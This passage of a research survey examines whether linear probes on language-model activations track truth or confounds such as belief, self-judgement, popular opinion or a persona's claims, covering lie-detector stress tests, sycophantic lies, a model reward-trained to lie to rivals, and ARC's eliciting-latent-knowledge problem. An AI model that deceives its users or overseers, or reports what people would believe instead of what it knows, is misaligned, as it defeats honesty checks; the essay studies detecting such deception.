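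The statements labeled true that models stopped calling true often had questionable labels. "Lima is in the United States" is true of the city in Ohio but not of Peru's capital, so its meaning is ambiguous. "A violin is a string" is at best a loose way of saying that a violin is a string instrument. Other statements used rare or technical words such as "ptomaine". When a statement is ambiguous, a model that stops calling it true may be more accurate than the dataset's label.

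### Five kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, instead label the fictional statement "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" simply as true. Their datasets cover five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The ethical statements describe behaviour, such as telling a jury the correct information, and count as true if people generally regard the behaviour as right.

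In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, even though the subjects are very different. A pluralist about truth might have expected a separate direction for each kind. But the labels for fiction and ethics are based on what a story says or what people approve of, so the probes could be detecting a signal for "this is the accepted answer", which would fit all five sets.

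The probes failed almost completely on two further sets, with an AUC of about 0.55. One contained sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its original answer to a science question and adopted the user's. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements went against what the user expected and counted as lies. Neither set is labelled by truth. The first is labelled by whether the model kept its own answer, which may have been wrong. In the second, a perfect truth detector would get an AUC of 0. The failures therefore show that a probe for truth detects dishonesty poorly, but not that it fails to generalise about truth.

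When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, it did well on every one. They concluded that general and specific directions exist side by side. To find both, they trained a probe on all the data, deleted its direction from the activations, and trained again. Repeating this gave several directions that each worked across all domains. After deleting four of these, they could still find directions that worked in one domain but performed close to chance elsewhere. Steering along the specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general one made it slightly worse. The model may therefore make little use of the direction that best fits a single definition of truth.

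They could also predict how well a probe would transfer, with an R² of 0.98, from a similarity measure between two probe directions *a* and *b*:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb),

where Σ describes how the activations vary in the test data. This is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. Since the test set's own probe is almost always right, a probe whose scores correlate with it will usually be right as well, and the near-perfect prediction is less of a discovery than it seems.

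Cho and colleagues found much worse transfer between five question-answering datasets: probes trained on one dataset had AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66. Joint training raised the AUCs to between 0.73 and 0.91. An evaluator who wants a general truth probe should apparently train it on as many kinds of statement as possible, but this makes it harder to find a new kind of statement to test it on.

### Beyond short English sentences

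Most of these studies use short English sentences about one relation, such as a city and its country, and the only negation is a plain "not". In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made true and false statements look less familiar by adding typos, rearranging sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, inserting negations, and translating them into French and Spanish. Before any changes, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had AUCs from 0.75 to 0.98 across four datasets, and at least 0.96 on the simplest. True and false statements separated less well as the altered text became less probable under the model. This held for ten models from four families, and even for questions that the model answered correctly in a normal test.

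Haller and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the altered statements, so a poor match between training and test data cannot explain the decline. They conclude that the models' knowledge is itself shallow. That may be right, but they probed only the last token, and a model may need more layers or more text to process an unusual sentence. Typos and machine translation can also change a sentence's meaning, in which case its original label no longer applies.

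It is uncertain whether larger models would do better. Marks and Tegmark found that probes generalised better on larger models, while Haller and colleagues found that separation may decline faster in larger Llama models, up to 70 billion weights. The *Trilemma* experiments tested models with up to about 14 billion weights, and Poulis and colleagues tested models with up to 9 billion. The strongest models are closed, so only the companies that run them can record their activations and repeat these tests.

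## What an internal truth signal tracks

A probe can separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly while tracking something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why researchers may not notice. Training and testing a probe requires unambiguous statements whose truth is settled, such as statements about cities. But most true statements in such a dataset are also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners, so a probe that tracks any of these properties scores about as well as one that tracks truth.

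### Six readings of a high score

Suppose a probe gives "Riga is in Latvia" a high score. The activations might reflect any of these:

- *truth*: Riga is in Latvia;
- *belief*: the model has learned that Riga is in Latvia and relies on it;
- *the coming answer*: the model is about to assert that Riga is in Latvia;
- *self-judgement*: the model would output "yes" if asked whether its answer is correct;
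- *popular opinion*: most people would say that Riga is in Latvia;
- *plausibility*: the sentence is likely text.

The table shows when these readings agree.

| Case | Truth | Belief | Coming answer | Self-judgement | Popular opinion | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Riga is in Latvia" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Riga is not in Peru" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
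| A popular myth that the model has learned to reject | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| A wrong birthday that the model learned from a mistaken page | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "The Earth is flat", while the model plays a flat-earther | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| "14 × 14 = 196", which the model outputs and then judges wrong | yes | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes |

If every true statement in a test is like the one about Riga and Latvia, a perfect score fits all six readings. A researcher can rule out plausibility only with cases like "Riga is not in Peru", and popular opinion only with cases like the myth. Belief and self-judgement are the hardest pair to separate, because when a model outputs 196 and then rejects it, whether it believed the answer depends on one's definition of belief.

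Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that a probe's reading of a sentence can also depend on related sentences that come before it. A probe may therefore be measuring whether a sentence is true given its context, which differs from plain truth when the context contains a falsehood.

### Human labels and the model's beliefs

Researchers train probes on human labels, which may differ from the model's beliefs. Suppose all the labels on 1,000 statements are correct and the model is wrong about 50 of the statements. A probe that tracked the model's beliefs perfectly would match 950 labels, while one that tracked popular opinion might match all 1,000. Choosing the more accurate probe would then mean choosing the one that doesn't track belief. The *Trilemma* experiments include a third class for statements the model knows nothing about, but this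 doesn't solve the problem, because a model with a wrong belief has still learned something.

An evaluator could instead use the model's own verdicts as labels. But the probe would then learn to predict verdicts, which the evaluator can get more easily by asking the model, and if the model misreports its beliefs, the labels will include the misreports. The evaluator could also drop every statement on which the model's verdict differs from the label. The remaining labels would then match both truth and belief, but this removes the only cases that could show which of the two the probe tracks.

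Researchers can also create disagreements on purpose. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on generated documents that treat a false fact as true, then applied truth probes to statements about that fact. On multiple-choice questions, the probes gave high readings to answers that fitted the false fact. They also did so for the original model, which had never seen the documents, so the probes may work badly on that format. Without this comparison, the readings would have looked like evidence that the training had implanted a belief.

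### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the readings to be mostly right on statements where we expect the model to have true beliefs. The argument is that beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if they help explain its success, and false beliefs would rarely do that. The requirement resembles the principle of charity in radical interpretation. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking only for beliefs that are reasonable given the training text, but reasonableness is much harder to test. Accuracy can't be tested on questions without agreed answers, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct, although those are often the questions for which we most want a probe.

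*Coherence* requires the readings to roughly obey logic and probability, to stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and to extend to compound sentences. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "The dog is to the left of the cup". We can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Contrast-consistent search showed that coherence alone is too weak to identify beliefs.

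*Uniformity* requires one decoding method to work across subjects. An evaluator could then train a probe on statements about cities and use it where nobody knows the answer. This requirement is pragmatic. A model might track truth with a different representation for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but an evaluator would have no single representation to read.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Suppose a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain, and it chooses the umbrella. If researchers pushed the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model switched to the newspaper, that would be evidence of use. It would also count against the coming-answer reading, because the statement about umbrellas is a reason for the answer, not the answer itself.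 Such tests are hard to design in general, because we don't know how a model combines its beliefs with everything else. For example, true beliefs would help a model to deceive as much as to inform, but the resulting texts would be quite different.

Not everyone thinks that belief requires an internal representation. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, finds it useful to attribute beliefs to any system whose behaviour is coherent enough to predict. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief work this way, but they look inside language models for practical reasons. Models offer less behavioural evidence than people do. For example, an economist can learn what someone believes by paying them for accurate forecasts, which doesn't work on a language model. However, researchers can inspect and change every activation in a model.

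Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes on whole activations and on the outputs of single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, which supports use. Coherence was moderate. Training on diverse data produced directions consistent across domains, which they count as uniformity. The results were especially encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays.

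This is the most direct evidence so far that some models have belief-like representations. The uniformity result is weaker than an evaluator needs, since a direction fitted to many subjects may still fail on a new one. The four criteria are also about belief, so even a probe that met them perfectly would give a high reading to a wrong birthday that the model had learned.

### Right answers that the model rejects

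A probe trained on right and wrong answers might detect whether the model judges an answer to be correct instead of whether it is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by looking for answers that the model misjudged. The experiment tested four models with 7 to 14 billion weights on mathematics problems and questions about film actors.

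1. The model answered each question eight times. Lu kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and picked one of each at random.
2. Lu recorded the activations at the last token of each answer.
3. In a separate step, the model had to output "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the model gave "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers.

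This produces four groups: right and endorsed (A), right and rejected (B), wrong and endorsed (C), wrong and rejected (D). A probe for correctness should rank B above C, and a probe for self-judgement should rank C above B. Using the letters for the groups' average activations, Lu defined two directions:

judgement direction = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

correctness direction = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

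They add up to A − D. An ordinary mean-difference probe finds roughly this difference when a model endorses most of its right answers and rejects most of its wrong ones. In Lu's simplified model of the activations, the longer component determines how that probe ranks B and C, as with the two directions for negated statements.

Lu then fitted the directions on one subject and tested them on the conflict cases of the other. Each cell gives two AUCs (0.5 is guessing), the first for fitting on mathematics and testing on films, the second for the reverse.

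| Model | Judgement direction, scored against self-judgement | Correctness direction, scored against correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750, 0.670 | 0.300, 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.823, 0.572 | 0.222, 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708, 0.781 | 0.286, 0.215 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.928, 0.776 | 0.167, 0.441 |

Every figure in the right-hand column is below 0.5. Since each conflict case is either right or endorsed but never both, an AUC of 0.222 for correctness is equivalent to an AUC of 0.778 for self-judgement. So even the direction built to isolate correctness tracked the model's judgement when applied to a new subject. This may be because "endorsed" is a coarse label. If a model endorses its right answers at 0.95 and its wrong ones at 0.8, subtracting C from A leaves some of the judgement in the result.

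An ordinary probe trained only on correctness labels did no better. It ranked wrong but endorsed answers above right but rejected ones in all eight tests, with AUCs from 0.567 to 0.874. The pattern also held on MMLU and TruthfulQA, two benchmarks Lu had not used for fitting. It remained after adjusting for answer length and probability, so plausibility alone can't explain the pattern.

These cases were selected because the model was confident and had given both a right and a wrong answer, so they don't show how often a probe would mislead an evaluator in ordinary use. The "self-judgement" might instead be familiarity, or commitment to an answer the model has already given. But if the probe detects what the model would endorse, it could still help someone evaluating honesty, who wants to know what the model takes to be right.

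### Probes during role-play

When a model plays a flat-earther, the answer it is about to give differs from what it would otherwise assert. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* examined 15 historical personas, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. For each persona, it compared false statements the person would have accepted (for Darwin, that the luminiferous aether transmits light) with false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

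The experiment also included two behavioural tests. In one, a user challenged the model after it had asserted the false claim, saying "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, the model had to answer a question whose answer depended on the false claim.

| Training | Rise in the probe's reading | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
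| Open Character Training, a longer procedure | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Training on bad medical advice causes emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful answers makes a model behave badly in general. It doesn't produce a historical persona. The probe figure for this training covers false claims about historical atrocities and the behavioural figures cover a wider set, so the rows aren't exactly comparable.

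Models trained on 300 answers took on the persona in 98.4% of identity tests, but the probe's reading barely moved, so it was evidently not tracking only what the persona would assert. Results for individual statements give this modest support. The model defended about 7% of statements with low readings and 27% of those with high readings.

After the training on 300 answers, the falsehoods these personas would have accepted had an average reading of 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before. These statements were apparently already at 0.38, more than a third of the way to "true", before any role-play. This suggests that plausibility played a part, since old scientific theories sound more like facts than ordinary falsehoods do.

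The statements were in the user's turn, so the probe was reading claims the model had received, not claims it had made. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) instead used 8,916 answers generated by three models with 27 to 70 billion weights. Half came from the ordinary assistant and half from 15 personas, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Orwell's Oceania.

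They define a model's *default belief* as the stance the ordinary assistant consistently takes when it has no incentive to lie. To find it, they sampled five answers to each question. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the default belief, even if it fits the persona.

A probe can do well on these answers by detecting the instruction to play a persona, because every false answer follows one. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed the true and the false answers after the same persona instruction. Three further tests set truth against a rival:

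- *Likelihood.* The prompt contains wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, which makes a false answer more likely than a true one.
- *Persona belief.* The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to assert it.
- *Compliance.* The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

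The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B and for five of the probes, described by their training data.

| Training data | Separate instructions | Same persona instruction | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare factual statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Factual statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
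| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Factual statements in a chat, plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The new probe in the last row was trained on data that include questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so that the true answer is both unlikely and contrary to the instruction. This training was designed to produce the probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance. Its score of 0.976 on personas is better evidence that it tracks truth, because no personas appeared in training.

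All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on compliance, and the exception did badly elsewhere. These probes must have picked up something like "this answer does what it should", which normally coincides with truth. Other confounders probably remain, since on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona instruction.

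Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question on which the ordinary assistant was wrong, so its default belief and the truth have the same labels throughout the data. The new probe clearly doesn't track the persona's belief, but the experiment can't show whether it tracks truth or the default belief.

### When the correct answer and the output coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reduces the problem to a game with one secret bit. The prompt states that an access flag is 0 or 1, and either an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model should give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the code that links letters to values changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by reading the letter.

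With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are the same. If we train a probe only on those trials, the labels for "truth" and "prescribed answer" are identical, and so is the resulting probe. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, which gives an exact relation for that probe:

AUC for truth + AUC for the prescribed answer = 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. A probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials and therefore, by the formula, 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A new probe, fitted on both kinds of trial, scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations, so they still contained the true value. Without the other two scores, the 0.006 could suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth.

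The new probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. The outcome also differed in two other models, which always gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit. Their ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. When the labels coincide in training, we can't tell in advance which property a probe will follow on new cases. Jayabahu cites Mallen and colleagues, who found that probes on middle layers usually track what the model knows, even when trained only on truthful contexts.

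Refitting a probe for each condition can also create differences between conditions. Under one set of instructions to Llama 3.1 8B, a refitted probe and a probe carried over from other instructions both scored perfectly on ally trials. On the same rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the carried-over probe scored 0.986. An evaluator who saw only the 0.080 might have concluded that the instructions had changed the model.

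The prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may be reading a retained copy of the input. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. The probe stayed at chance until layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that it was reading something the model had computed. However, Jayabahu could not train a model to deceive reliably in this version.

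### A reporter trained on human labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, uses a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault to describe the general problem. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans let a thief take the diamond and leave a fake picture in front of the camera. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the theft, but the diamond looks safe to a person watching the video.

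The designers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. They train it on simple situations in which people can be sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters would do equally well:

- The *direct translator* finds the diamond's location in the predictor's representation and reports it in human terms.
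- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

A truthful reporter and a human simulator, which reports what people would believe, give the same answers wherever people are right. They differ when people are shown a fake picture of the diamond, because the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people make mistakes in the labels, training favours the simulator, which copies those mistakes. A probe is a simple kind of reporter, and one that acts as a human simulator would read popular opinion.

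Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works in the worst case. They propose one, search for a case in which it fails, and try again.

| Remedy | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Someone who secretly tampered with the camera supplies the labels | The reporter simulates the most careful human observer, who is still fooled by methods no human understands |
| AI assistants improve people's understanding before they label | The predictor may learn things more cheaply than anyone can explain them |
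| Penalise complicated reporters | If the predictor's model of the world is very unlike ours, translating it may be more complicated than simulating a person |
| Penalise slow reporters | For the same reason, translating may also take longer |

A later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. In its *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center objects that a bad reporter could use that state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the video.

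These counterexamples describe hypothetical predictors, so they show only what could happen. Real training might well produce the translator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* restates the problem with causal diagrams and says that one natural way for an agent to generalise is to give answers that people would evaluate as true. But the model in Lu's experiments offers a third possibility, that the signal follows the model's own judgement, which might be right where people are wrong.

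The report considers only questions with clear answers, such as whether a diamond is in the room, and doesn't count borderline cases as failures. It therefore assumes that each question has a definite meaning and that each answer is either true or false. The remaining difficulty is getting access to the answer.

### What would favour a truth reading

The most practical reply is to train on cases where the candidates disagree, as Jayabahu and von Klinski et al. did. This works for the rivals that a researcher has thought of and can reverse. It needs labelled examples of deception, which an evaluator may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving. It also can't supply correct labels for cases where every available person is wrong.

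*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) presents a method meant to avoid this problem. The method trains a model under oversight of varying quality, with the quality given as an input, and in deployment asks for answers that suit an ideal evaluator. If better evaluators are right more often, the model might extrapolate to true answers, or to the answers of a very well-informed person who shares everyone's blind spots.

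Another reply is to run causal tests. The steering results of Marks and Tegmark illustrate that an effect on a model's outputs doesn't show what a direction means. Conversely, in Jayabahu's game, one probe read the truth perfectly, but steering the reward-trained Gemma along its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 false answers truthful. A more informative test would alter one belief and examine its consequences. If we push "Riga is in Latvia" towards falsehood, the model should also change its answers about which country's laws apply in Riga and which borders a train from there to Vilnius crosses, while its answers about Tallinn stay the same. A direction that represents the answer the model is about to give, or "yes", would not produce that pattern.

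No probe can track truth in every case. If a model learned the wrong date for someone's birthday and nothing else in its training bears on the date, a probe cannot find the right one. A more realistic interpretation is that the signal tracks truth wherever the model has the information, even when a role, an instruction or the model's own judgement conflicts with the truth.

A researcher could test that version by fixing the probe in advance and applying it to subjects missing from its training, reversing each rival in turn. The probe would have to rank right answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses. The transferred probes in Lu's experiments failed to do this. Gekhman and colleagues' results give some reason for hope, since their probe ranked answers better than the model's own verdicts did, though they trained it on similar questions.

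Expert opinion is the hardest alternative to rule out. As with separating it from "true" in a model's vocabulary, the test requires statements that experts get wrong. If a fixed probe had rated many such statements false before a later measurement or a computer-checked proof refuted them, that would be strong evidence that the probe tracks truth, though one or two successes could be luck.
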